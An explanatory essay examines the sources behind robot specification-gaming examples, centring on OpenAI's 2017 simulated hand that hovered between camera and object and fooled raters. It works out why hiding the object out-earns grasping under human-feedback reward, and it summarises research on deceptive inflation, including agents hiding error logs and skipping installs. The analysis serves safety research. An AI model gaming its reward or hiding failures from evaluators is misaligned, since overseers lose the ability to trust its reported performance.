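# Robot examples of specification gaming that rest on videos, tweets and blog posts

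## Specification-gaming lists and the sources behind their robot entries

Specification gaming, which many researchers also call reward hacking, is behaviour that literally satisfies an objective without achieving what the designer intended. It occurs in evolved programs, game-playing systems and language models, but some of the most frequently retold cases involve robots, such as a vacuum cleaner that drove backwards and a simulated hand that hovered in front of the object it should have grasped. Many retellings draw on one crowdsourced list rather than the original source. For roughly half of the list's robot cases, the original source is a blog post, video, bug report or tweet, and these vary widely in how much evidence they provide.

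### Reward, policy and a flipped block

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the robot senses, such as joint angles or camera images, into its next action. The designer's intention affects what the system learns only through the reward and the training environment. If something other than the intended task also earns a high reward, the system may well learn to do that instead. Evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring of many random variants, use a fitness score in place of a reward, and variants can likewise score well without doing the intended task.

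*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on the site of the AI company DeepMind, gives the example of a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. If the two blocks are the same size, that face is about one block-height above the table whether the red block stands on the blue one or lies upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the red block, which earned about the same reward as stacking it and was much easier than lifting, carrying and placing it.

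Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. This matters for robots because many of the robot cases come from simulators, and some result from a fault in the simulated physics, with no obvious flaw in the reward. One example in their post is a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, shown in a clip from a hobbyist's YouTube channel.

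They also concede that they have no objective way to tell gaming from a welcome surprise. Their example of a welcome surprise is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts during its match against Lee Sedol. To tell the two apart, a viewer needs some knowledge of what the designer wanted and what the reward was, and a ten-second clip may not include either.

### How the list came about

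Victoria Krakovna, the first author of that post, has kept the list since April 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) merged several people's existing collections into one spreadsheet and linked to a form through which anyone could submit more examples. She thanked the essayist Gwern Branwen and the machine-learning researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others. She also wrote that the behaviour should clearly be a hack and not just a poor solution.

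Krakovna counted 30 entries in the spreadsheet at its launch and 20 more that later came in through the form. She and her colleagues gave a total of around 60 in April 2020. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions another batch of submissions after a burst of attention. Posts on the forum LessWrong were still linking to the 2018 announcement in July 2026.

Krakovna decides whether each submission fits the definition, and she shortens or clarifies some of the summaries. She estimated that the first 50 entries had taken her about ten hours, too little time to rerun any of the experiments. An entry's presence on the list is evidence that someone reported the behaviour and that Krakovna judged it to be gaming, but not that a second person has seen it happen.

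A full copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has sat in a public code repository since 29 April 2024. Its contents are probably older than that, since none of its 62 entries bears a year later than 2021. Each entry has up to eight fields:

- a title and a one- or two-sentence description of the behaviour
- a link to a video or image, if there is one
- the authors, usually as a surname and a year
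- the original source, and a link to it
- a field headed "Source / Credit", and a link for that too

The original source and the credit are easy to confuse. The original source is supposed to be where the case first appeared. The credit goes to whoever passed the case on to the list, who may have had no part in the experiment. For the Lego block, the original source is a 2017 robotics paper, and the credit goes to Irpan, who had retold the story in a blog post. Twelve of the 62 entries credit a 2018 collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computing by Joel Lehman and colleagues, and ten credit Branwen. Citing either of those for a robot's behaviour means citing a retelling.

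The original-source field does not always hold an original source in the strict sense, which is the earliest public statement by someone who saw the behaviour first-hand. For example, the soccer entry concerns a robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. The 2024 copy lists a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues as the original source. But *Goal Misgeneralisation*, an undated page adapted later from the list, attributes the case to "Andrew and Teller, cited in Ng et al", so the case in the 1999 paper came from someone else's account.

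### The robot entries, sorted by source

Which entries count as robots is partly a matter of judgement. Here, an entry counts only if the learning system controls a machine with a body of fixed design, physical or simulated: an arm, a hand, a wheeled base or a walker. This excludes video game characters, models of human muscle, vehicles such as boats and bicycles, and creatures whose bodies evolve along with their behaviour. The sliding walker is included, although it appears under "evolved creatures" in the list, because Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a simulated robot.

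Twelve of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy pass. The table sorts them by what the original-source link leads to.

| Original source | Entry | Year in the list | What the robot did | Clip linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Gripper | 2015 | Hit a box so as to force open its own disabled gripper | Yes |
| Paper | Half Cheetah spinning | 2021 | Reached high speed by spinning | Yes |
| Paper | Lego stacking | 2017 | Flipped the block it should have stacked | Yes |
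| Paper | Line following robot | 2004 | Reversed along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns | No |
| Paper | Soccer | 1999 | Vibrated against the ball | No |
| Blog post | Goal classifiers | 2019 | Moved its arm in an odd way that an image classifier scored as success | Yes |
| Blog post | Minitaur | 2017 | Dropped the ball on its back into a leg joint and kept moving | Yes |
| Blog post | Robot hand | 2017 | Moved between the camera and the object | Yes |
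| Video | Evolved creatures - self-intersection | 2019 | Clipped one leg into the other and slid | Yes |
| Video | Pancake | 2018 | Threw the pancake as high as it could | Yes |
| Bug report | Block moving | 2018 | Moved the table instead of the block | No |
| Tweet | Roomba | None | Drove backwards, where it had no bumpers | No |

That makes five papers, three blog posts, two videos, one bug report and one tweet. Seven of the twelve robot entries link to something other than a paper, compared with about 15 of the other 50 entries, sorted the same way. Robot cases on this list therefore rely more on informal sources than the rest, though the comparison is rough because there are only twelve of them.

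Two of the placements are debatable. The robot-hand entry gives a research paper's title as its original source but links to a blog post by OpenAI, which ran the experiment. Counting it as a paper would make the split six and six. The pancake entry links to a project page on a site run by Unity, which makes software for building games, and is under "video" because no other heading fits better.

A looser rule would change the count more. Including evolved bodies, the bicycle, the running human skeleton and the robots of one video game would add ten entries, eight of which are backed by papers. The other two are a creature that was supposed to cling to a ceiling, known from a YouTube video, and a long-legged walker that its designer described in an online article. In total, 13 of the 22 entries would then be backed by papers.

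*Goal Misgeneralisation* is a later, adapted version of the list, with 69 entries, some of them from 2023. Its title is a misnomer, because goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, and the list's keepers collect those cases separately. Compared with the 2024 copy, the page adds nine entries, most of them about language models, and omits two. One of the omitted entries is the Roomba, and it is unclear whether Krakovna or whoever adapted the list removed it. The only new robot entry is a simulated walker that learned to move around on one leg, and it comes from a paper. The number of robot entries therefore stays at twelve, of which six rest on papers and none on a tweet.

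The adapted page also splits most descriptions into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. This is an improvement because a compiler who has to fill in all three fields has to decide what the reward was, which exposes gaps that a lively one-sentence summary would hide.

### Five questions for each case

The kind of source settles less than one might expect. A blog post by the person who ran the experiment, with footage and code, can be better evidence than a paper that mentions somebody else's anecdote in passing. Writers on AI safety also disagree about how much weight a single unrepeated anecdote can bear. It helps to put the same questions to every case:

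1. **Did the author see the behaviour first-hand?** The soccer entry fails here, in spite of its paper.
2. **Does the source show the behaviour or only assert it?** Eight of the twelve robot entries link to a clip. A clip is good evidence that the movement took place at least once. It is weak evidence about why it took place, or how often.
3. **Does the source state the reward?** Without the reward, nobody can tell gaming from ordinary failure. A robot that moves oddly because of a loose wire, or because its training stopped too early, is not exploiting anything.
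4. **Can someone run it again?** That takes the code, or at least a description from which another person could rebuild the robot's surroundings, its reward and the learning algorithm.
5. **Does the list's wording match the source?** Descriptions drift even when everyone means well.

The description of the Lego block example has drifted slightly between sources. In the 2024 copy, the arm earns its reward once the bottom face of the red block rises above a threshold. In the DeepMind post, the reward is the height of that face, given only while the arm is not touching the block. *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes the misspecified goal as maximising the height and does not mention touching. Flipping the block earns the reward under the first two descriptions. Under the third, an arm could score higher by lifting the block as high as it can reach and holding it there than by flipping it. Someone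 rebuilding the experiment from the list alone would have to guess which reward was used.

The Half Cheetah entry is a useful test of the questions because it cites both a tweet and a paper. The Half Cheetah is a flat, two-legged simulated runner, a standard test in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The entry credits Nathan Lambert and links to his tweet, but its original-source field lists a 2021 paper by Baohe Zhang and colleagues on tuning the settings of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions. Lambert co-wrote the paper, so the tweet comes from someone close to the experiment.

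The entry does fairly well on the next three questions. It links to a clip whose web address contains Lambert's user name, and it describes the reward as "maximum forward velocity". Someone trying to rerun the experiment would also have a decent chance of success, since the test body is public and a paper describes the learning method, although a software update can remove a simulator bug.

The two wordings differ on whether an overflow error caused the high speed or resulted from it. (An overflow error occurs when a number grows too large for the computer to store.) According to the older wording, in the 2024 copy, the algorithm exploits the velocity reward, "resulting in overflow error and visual hilarity". In *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the algorithm exploits an overflow error and so reaches high speed by spinning. In the first account, the pursuit of speed breaks the simulation, while in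 the second the system has learned to use a fault in the simulator. Both would probably count as specification gaming in Krakovna's broad sense, but only the second is a clear case of exploiting a simulator bug. A careful writer could cite the clip for the spinning and the paper for the learning method, and would leave the cause open until someone has checked both wordings against what Zhang and colleagues wrote.

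## The simulated hand: what OpenAI published in 2017

The robot-hand entry rests on a paper and a blog post, but only the blog post describes the behaviour. OpenAI published the post, *Learning from human preferences*, on 13 June 2017. In it, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray presented a way to train a system on people's choices between short video clips, so that nobody has to write a reward function. Most of the post is about successes, such as a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. The hand comes up near the end, under the heading "Challenges".

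### Three sentences and an animation

OpenAI describes the case in three sentences and an animation. It first warns that in some domains its system can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". It then gives the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". After the animation, OpenAI says it addressed this particular problem by adding visual cues, the thick white lines in the animation, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth.

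The trick works because a camera image is flat. Everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot in the picture, so a hand well in front of an object can cover it just as a hand closed around it would. A hand closer to the camera looks larger, but a viewer with no reference for size or distance may not notice. The white lines presumably provided that reference.

The authors leave out most of what a reader would need to judge how strong the example is:

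- how many times they trained the robot, and in how many of those runs the behaviour appeared
- when in training it appeared, since they print no learning curve for the task
- who rated the clips, how many pairs they compared and what instructions they had
- which robot and which object they used, and where the camera stood
- whether the robot learned to grasp once the lines were there

Even the word "simulated" is an inference, because the passage mentions only "a robot". It is a safe inference, since elsewhere in the post the authors describe their tests as simulated robotics and Atari games.

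OpenAI describes the backflip in much more detail than the grasping task, for which it provides nothing comparable. It reports the amount of feedback (about 900 comparisons), the evaluator's time (under an hour) and the robot's simulated experience during that time (about 70 hours). The authors also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and they include the code so that readers can train the robot on it themselves.

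OpenAI uses the same animation to show the robot only appearing to grasp the object and to show the white lines, so the clip of the failure already contains the fix. The team may have replayed an old policy with the lines drawn in. Or the robot may have kept covering the object for a while after the lines appeared, in which case the fix was slower or less complete than "addressed" suggests. It is unclear from the post which happened, so the animation is not evidence that the fix worked.

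### The paper that the entry names

The robot-hand row of *Specification Gaming Examples* lists "Christiano et al, 2017" as the authors and "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" as the original source. But the link beside that title leads to OpenAI's post, and the clip link leads to the post's animation. The post's web address at the time contained the paper's title, which may explain the mix-up. The credit field is empty, and Krakovna may well have added this case herself, since the paper's authors thank her for reading a draft.

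*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) does not include the simulated hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, none of which involves grasping. The version they presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 has the same tasks and games, and the fourth version of the paper, from February 2023, still has no grasping task.

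The robotics tasks are standard ones in MuJoCo. The paper's appendix reprints the instructions that contractors received for each.

| Task | What the rater should prefer | Who rated |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Body moving right; if tied, body higher up | Contractors |
| Walker | Body moving right; if tied, body higher up | Contractors |
| Swimmer | Body moving right as fast as possible | Contractors |
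| Cheetah | Robot moving right as fast as possible | An author |
| Ant | Robot upright, or failing that as high as possible; if tied, moving right faster | Contractors |
| Reacher | Green dot on the arm close to a red dot | An author |
| Pendulum | Pendulum pointing roughly up | Contractors |
| Double pendulum | Both pendulums roughly up, cart near the middle of its track | Contractors |

Reacher comes closest to the grasping task, but its arm only has to reach a spot and has nothing to pick up.

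Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours that had no ready-made reward, giving the feedback themselves. The Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and the Half Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In the driving game Enduro, the system learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars.

This matters for the hand because the post does not identify its evaluators. If the grasping run was another experiment of this kind, they may have been OpenAI researchers who knew the system well. If it was run like most of the standard tasks, they were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. The example would be more striking if researchers had mistaken a hovering hand for a grasp.

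The paper suggests how many grasping runs there might have been. Each of its learning curves for human feedback comes from a single run, while the robotics curves for computer-generated feedback average five. If the team treated grasping like these human-feedback experiments, there was only one run, and we can't tell from it how often the behaviour occurs.

DeepMind, which collaborated on the research, published its own post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the day before OpenAI's. It does not mention the hand. Its example of a failure comes from the video game Pong, where a system learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. The list has a separate entry for this failure, which also names the paper and links to a company's blog post. The paper does support that entry, because Christiano and colleagues describe the endless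 volleys too.

Ray signed OpenAI's post but is not among the paper's six authors, which is weak evidence that OpenAI ran the grasping experiment as a side project. A writer who wants to cite the hand should cite the post, because citing the paper would wrongly suggest that the case has a described method, a count of runs and a peer review.

### How people's choices become a reward

The paper is still the best guide to how a robot could have learned to do this, because the post describes the same method in less detail. Alongside the policy, the method trains a second neural network, the reward model, which predicts what a human would prefer (the paper's term is "reward predictor"). Training consists of three processes that run side by side:

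1. The policy moves the robot around and adjusts itself to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts the robot's behaviour into clips and shows a human rater two of them at a time. The rater chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model adjusts itself to fit all the choices that the raters have made so far.

The clips last between one and two seconds, and 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare a pair. They saw less than 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

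To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues assume that a rater is more likely to choose a clip the more reward it contains. Call the two clips A and B, and let R(A) and R(B) be the predicted reward summed over each clip. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. Only the difference between the two sums matters. With equal sums the probability is 50%, and with a difference of 1 in A's favour it is about 73%. Training changes the reward model so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible under this formula.

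A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two sums together. If the rater clicks "can't tell", the software discards the pair, so a policy isn't directly penalised for behaviour that is hard to judge.

In the paper's robotics tasks, the rater watches a video, while the reward model receives the robot's action and the physical state of the simulation, such as positions and velocities. In the Atari games, the reward model receives images. The grasping run may have worked the same way as the robotics tasks, but this is an inference, since OpenAI does not describe the reward model's inputs in that run.

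If it did, the reward model probably had enough information to distinguish a hand around the object from a hand in front of it. But it would not have learned to do so from its training data, because the raters' choices treated the two alike. If the reward model received camera images instead, its input would also have been much the same in both cases. Either way, the hovering hand ends up with a high predicted reward. OpenAI's account is brief but plausible, mainly because it requires only that raters misjudge depth, not a bug in the simulator or an unusual learning algorithm.

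Details in the paper suggest that Christiano and colleagues had thought about what raters can and cannot see. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques (the turning forces at the joints), but they removed that penalty because a person watching the robot cannot see torques. When the method failed to get past the first level of the game Q*bert with human feedback, they suggested that short clips of the game may be too confusing to judge.

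In the pendulum task, the pendulum sometimes left the screen, and raters were instructed to prefer one they could see, provided it had not fallen, to one they could not. A similar rule for grasping would have helped when the object was obviously missing from the picture, but not when a rater believed the hand was holding it.

The hand also differs from the Pong failure in its cause, which affects the remedy. According to Leike and colleagues, the Pong system went wrong when human feedback stopped early in training. The policy then reached situations that no rater had judged, and the reward model overestimated their value. Continued feedback is a natural remedy, and Leike and colleagues present the rater's ability to spot and correct bad behaviour as a crucial safety feature of the method. With the hand, though, a rater who misjudges depth keeps approving the wrong clips, so more feedback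 of the same kind only strengthens the error.

The way the software selects clips could make this worse. In the paper, the reward model averages the outputs of three networks, and raters see the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. Once all three had learned to give high ratings to a hand that covered the object, raters might rarely have seen it paired with an obvious miss again.

### Why hiding the ball can pay better than grasping it

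A calculation with invented numbers, and a set-up simpler than any real training run, shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the object is a ball and each clip shows one attempt, which ends in one of three ways: the hand grasps the ball, hides it from the camera, or visibly misses it.

Suppose also that raters cannot tell a real grasp from a hidden ball, and that they prefer either one to a visible miss 9 times in 10. When they compare a real grasp with a hidden ball, they choose at random or call a tie, so the reward model learns to give both the same reward.

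Set the reward for a miss at zero and call the reward for the other two outcomes d. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires

exp(d) / (exp(d) + 1) = 0.9

which gives exp(d) = 9, so d = ln 9, or about 2.2.

A policy that tries to grasp the ball and succeeds with probability q earns 2.2 × q on average. A policy that moves the hand in front of the ball earns 2.2 every time, if that always works. Hiding the ball therefore earns more whenever q is below 1. For example, the grasping policy averages 1.1 when q is 0.5 and about 2.0 when q is 0.9. At q = 1 the two policies tie, so a robot that already hides the ball still gains nothing by learning to grasp it.

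Hiding the ball will not always work either. If it succeeds with probability h and otherwise looks like a miss, it is the better strategy whenever h is greater than q. That condition is easy to meet early in training, because the robot can hide the ball by moving its hand anywhere on the line between the ball and the camera, while grasping requires it to bring its fingers to the right place and close them at the right moment. A robot that starts with random movements will probably hide the ball by chance much sooner than it grasps it.

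The full formula in Christiano and colleagues' paper assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. With this correction, the reward gap has to be ln 17, or about 2.8, for raters to choose the higher-reward option 9 times in 10. The comparison between the two policies doesn't change, because hiding and grasping still earn the same reward.

The raters in this example overestimate the robot's performance, crediting it with a success it has not had. Scott Emmons describes a formal theory of such overestimates in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview about learning from human feedback.

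The same arithmetic shows why it matters that OpenAI did not publish the result after the fix. Suppose the white lines help enough that raters prefer a real grasp to a hidden ball 3 times in 4. The gap in reward is then ln 3, or about 1.1, which leaves 1.1 for hiding the ball and 2.2 for a real grasp. Trying to grasp the ball therefore earns more only if it succeeds more than half the time. A robot that has spent its training covering the ball has had little practice at picking it up, and with a success rate of, say, 30%, it would still earn more by hiding the ball.

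A cue that clearly improves the raters' judgement might still leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. To remove the incentive altogether, the raters would have to see through the trick well enough to score a hidden ball no higher than a miss. They may have done so, since OpenAI's word "easy" suggests that the lines worked well for them, but the post has no footage or figures showing how the robot behaved afterwards.

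### What the authors have said elsewhere

Amodei spoke about the research several times that summer. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), published the same day as OpenAI's post, he discussed ways to reduce the human feedback needed, such as letting people point to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour. He also said that the results so far were limited to very simple environments. The article quotes OpenAI's warning that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition, but omits the robot example that immediately follows it in the post.

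Three weeks later, a blogger published *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him. The summary explains how the system requests feedback where it is most uncertain, but does not mention the hand.

Later in July, Amodei told the podcast host Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. OpenAI presented the post as representative of that team's work, so probably few people watched the hand being trained.

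In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later wrote that he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly to encourage others to look for fixes to the deeper problems with training AI on human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training impractical because the evaluations were expensive, so they took little interest in those problems. This may help explain why a post announcing a success also publicised a failure. The example also suited a point the post's authors already wanted to make, which is a mild reason to wish they had published more about it.

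None of this adds a run count or a learning curve to the three sentences OpenAI published in 2017. One of the authors may have given a fuller account in a talk or a comment thread, but people who cite the case don't rely on one.

OpenAI has published part of what someone would need to repeat the experiment. In August 2017 it released RL-Teacher, a version of its training code, which it announced in *Gathering human feedback*. The package contains a reward model, an example agent and a web page on which people can compare clips. It has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents. OpenAI's sample command trains the Reacher arm, and the announcement does not mention a grasping task.

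Anyone rerunning the experiment would therefore have to choose the hand, the object, the camera angle and the instructions to the raters. The camera angle alone could decide the outcome, since a second view from the side would reveal a hovering hand. A rerun that produced the same trick would show that the method can lead to it under some reasonable set-up, but not how often OpenAI's own robot did it.

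## The simulated hand: did it deceive its evaluators?

OpenAI described the hand both as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators" and as a robot that "only appeared to be grasping" the object. Only the first phrase suggests that the policy did something to the evaluators. The post also connects the hand's position to its appearance with "so that", which can introduce either a purpose or a result. Later writers mostly chose purpose, and some added details that are not in the post.

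### How the wording changed

In the list, the hand "pretends to grasp" the object. Pretending implies knowing that the grasp is not real, and the robot almost certainly did not know that.

In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering between the camera and the object. This wording presents fooling someone as what the robot learned, and reduces OpenAI's "evaluators" to one person. They don't mention the white lines that OpenAI added as depth cues, and say only that additional feedback can correct attempts to exploit a faulty reward model.

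On OpenAI's page, the animation's text description mentions a yellow sphere on a platform and a red sphere floating above it. OpenAI does not explain the red sphere, but in simulated manipulation tasks a floating marker often shows where the object should end up. If the red sphere served that purpose, the robot had to lift the ball as well as hold it, and a rater could have spotted the failure by checking whether the ball ever reached the marker.

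*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, August 2023), a survey of systems that have learned to mislead people, gives the fullest retelling, under the heading "Deceiving the human reviewer". It adds that reviewers approved of the result, that this approval reinforced the behaviour, and that the hand had never touched the ball. The first two additions follow from the training method if the raters really were fooled. Nothing OpenAI published implies the third. A single clip cannot show what happened in the rest of training, and a robot that starts with random movements would probably bump into the ball now and then.

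Park and colleagues also leave out the white lines, and they cite the research paper, which has no grasping task. But unlike the shorter retellings, they say that the deception emerged without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator. They attribute the deception to the structure of the training environment.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the mildest version. It mentions in passing that evaluators "misinterpreted the movement of a robot hand in simulation", which attributes the mistake to the evaluators. Lang and colleagues credit "Amodei et al.", which matches the author line of OpenAI's post and not that of the accompanying paper, so they seem to have cited the right source.

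So the wording did not simply get stronger with time. The more serious problem is that later accounts leave out the fix. Someone at OpenAI must have noticed that the hand was not holding anything, because otherwise OpenAI would not have written the post or added the white lines. A reader who knows only the later accounts could easily conclude that everyone involved was fooled.

### Three explanations for one animation

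Most of these retellings assume that the raters' mistakes caused the behaviour, because training reinforced whatever the raters chose over a visible miss. OpenAI's researchers evidently believed this too, and they had seen more of the training than a single clip shows.

The animation would look much the same if the hand had just been bad at grasping. It might have reached for the ball, stopped short, and happened to stop on the camera's side. A rater would still have been wrong about the outcome, but the hand would not have learned to stop there from raters' mistakes. Grasping is difficult and near misses are common, so this explanation is somewhat plausible. OpenAI presumably chose the clip because it illustrated the problem well, so we can't infer from it how the robot usually behaved.

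Hovering may also have been a temporary stage in the robot's learning. A robot has to bring its hand close to a ball before it can pick the ball up. If raters first rewarded it for getting close and later for lifting the ball, hovering would have appeared for a while and then faded even without the white lines. The raters' mistakes could have encouraged hovering during that period, so this explanation is compatible with the first.

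Four kinds of record would help to separate them.

| Record | Raters' mistakes produced the hovering | The hand was failing to grasp | Hovering was a passing stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate from a second camera | Stays low while ratings improve | Stays low whether or not ratings improve | Starts low, then rises without a fix |
| Ratings over time | Hovering becomes more common after raters start to prefer it | Hovering is just as common before raters have had any influence | Hovering wins comparisons early, then loses to real grasps |
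| New run with depth cues from the start | Hovering is rare | The hand still stops short, but raters mark it down | Hovering may appear briefly |
| New run with the camera moved | The hand hovers on the new line of sight | The hand stops where it did before | The hand may hover anywhere at first, then grasps |

Moving the camera would be especially informative. A hand that earns its reward by covering the ball would have to follow the camera, but there is no reason to expect this of a hand that is merely clumsy. In a simulator, the test would require little more than a second training run and another round of ratings.

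OpenAI's fix resembles the run with depth cues. OpenAI's statement that the lines "addressed" the problem suggests that the raters' mistakes were the cause, because the lines changed what people could see without changing the physics of grasping. But better ratings would also help a clumsy robot improve, so the statement is not conclusive. The raters' mistakes still seem the most likely cause, mainly because the people who ran the experiment thought so and because this explanation requires few assumptions.

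### Whether "deception" is the right word

Park and colleagues define deception as regularly causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Patterns*, keeps this definition almost word for word.

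If the raters' mistakes did produce the hovering, the hand fits this definition quite well. The false belief is that the robot is holding the ball, and the outcome is a good rating. Training preserved the behaviour because the belief led to the rating, which is enough to justify the phrase "as a means to".

Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, defends a definition of this kind in the AXRP interview. He and his colleagues deliberately ignored what goes on inside the agent. They require only that it learns, by trial and error, to do things that worsen a person's beliefs and serve its own objective. His example is a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, oddly, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Few people would call this deception if the robot was only opening the door, but Emmons thinks the word fits if training made the robot open the door because doing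 so earned it a thumbs-up.

Many biologists are willing to call it deception when a moth scares off a bird with eye-like spots on its wings, even if the moth has no idea what a bird is. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues', bases its formal definition on signalling theory from the study of animal deception.

Still, there are good reasons not to call this deception. In everyday use, a deceiver wants someone to believe something false. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the hand represented its raters, let alone their beliefs. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers include intention in their definitions of deception, and the hand would almost certainly not meet those definitions.

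The functional definition is also stricter than it first seems. Park and colleagues require a systematic pattern, but OpenAI published one animation with no count of runs. They also require the false belief to serve some outcome. If the hand was merely failing to grasp, its position did not depend on what anyone believed, and it was no more deceptive than a stick that looks bent in water. Calling the hand deceptive, even in the functional sense, therefore assumes a particular account of how the behaviour arose.

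Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out another difficulty to Emmons. If deception is defined by what people actually believe, whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how good those people are at forming beliefs. The same hand movements would deceive a rater with poor depth perception but not one with good depth perception. This is awkward if "deceptive" describes the robot alone, but less so if it describes the robot and its raters together, which is probably how Emmons would want us to read it.

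Park and colleagues' survey includes the hand alongside examples such as CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. CICERO arranged with one player to betray another, then promised the victim its protection. Park and colleagues introduce their subject as "much closer to explicit manipulation" than the ordinary errors of chatbots, which describes CICERO well but the hand rather poorly. A reader who sees both under one label may well think that the robot had a plan.

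My overall view would be that the word does little harm among specialists who share the functional definition and is misleading almost everywhere else.

 "The hand fooled its evaluators" reports the same event and says less about the robot.

### A theory of raters who see only part of the scene

Lang and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically. In their model, the robot sees the whole state of the world, while the human sees only an observation, such as a flat picture, and forms a belief about which states could have produced it. The human then compares clips by the return (total reward) they expect under that belief. Otherwise, the human's choices follow the same Bradley-Terry formula as in the 2017 method.

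Four averages describe any policy:

- J, the return it really earns
- J_obs, the return the human believes it earns
- E⁺, the amount by which the human overestimates it, counting underestimates as zero
- E⁻, the amount by which the human underestimates it, counting overestimates as zero

Every gap between belief and reality is an overestimate or an underestimate, so

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Training on human feedback pushes up J_obs, because the feedback reflects only what the human believes. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the resulting policy has both a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the truly best policy, meaning that the human overestimates the robot more and the robot looks better as a result.

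They call the opposite failure *overjustification*, which occurs when both E⁻ and J are lower. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done. The supervisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem concerns cases where no policy both looks best and is truly best. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation rises. The right side can rise only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

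Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Suppose also that the best policy the robot can learn grasps the ball 8 times in 10 and visibly misses otherwise, and that a rater who sees the hand covering the ball is 90% sure that the hand has grasped it.

| Policy | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball 8 times in 10 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
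| Hides the ball every time | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Hiding the ball looks better (0.9 against 0.72) but achieves nothing. It meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. It also meets both conditions for overjustification, because evaluators cannot underestimate a robot that achieves nothing. The label "overjustification" is misleading here, since hiding the ball gives evaluators no information.

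A more suspicious rater would not solve the problem. If the rater is only 30% sure that a covered ball means a grasp, hiding the ball earns 0.3 and grasping it earns 0.24. Suspicion reduces both rewards by the same factor, so hiding still earns more as long as the rater gives a covered ball any credit. If the rater gives none, both policies earn zero, and the reward doesn't teach the robot to grasp.

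Building the rater's limited view into the learning algorithm doesn't necessarily help either. Lang and colleagues prove that some differences between outcomes can remain impossible to recover, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the human's beliefs. If grasping the ball always looks identical to hiding it, no amount of feedback can reveal which one the human values. On this analysis, OpenAI's white lines were the right type of fix because they changed what the rater saw. A second camera would have worked the same way, as would longer clips in which the robot had to carry the ball somewhere.

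Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two tiny software tasks in which a simulated human reads a log file. In one, the agent has to install graphics software and can hide any error messages. The agent learned to hide errors when the human was not suspicious enough of a missing message.

The other task more closely resembles the simulated hand case. The agent has to install NumPy, a package for the programming language Python. A successful installation normally leaves no message in the log, and neither does skipping it. When the human was 90% confident that no message meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. Like the hidden ball in the example above, this counted as both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

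Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that took the human's limited view into account. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of the four settings they tested. The other method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

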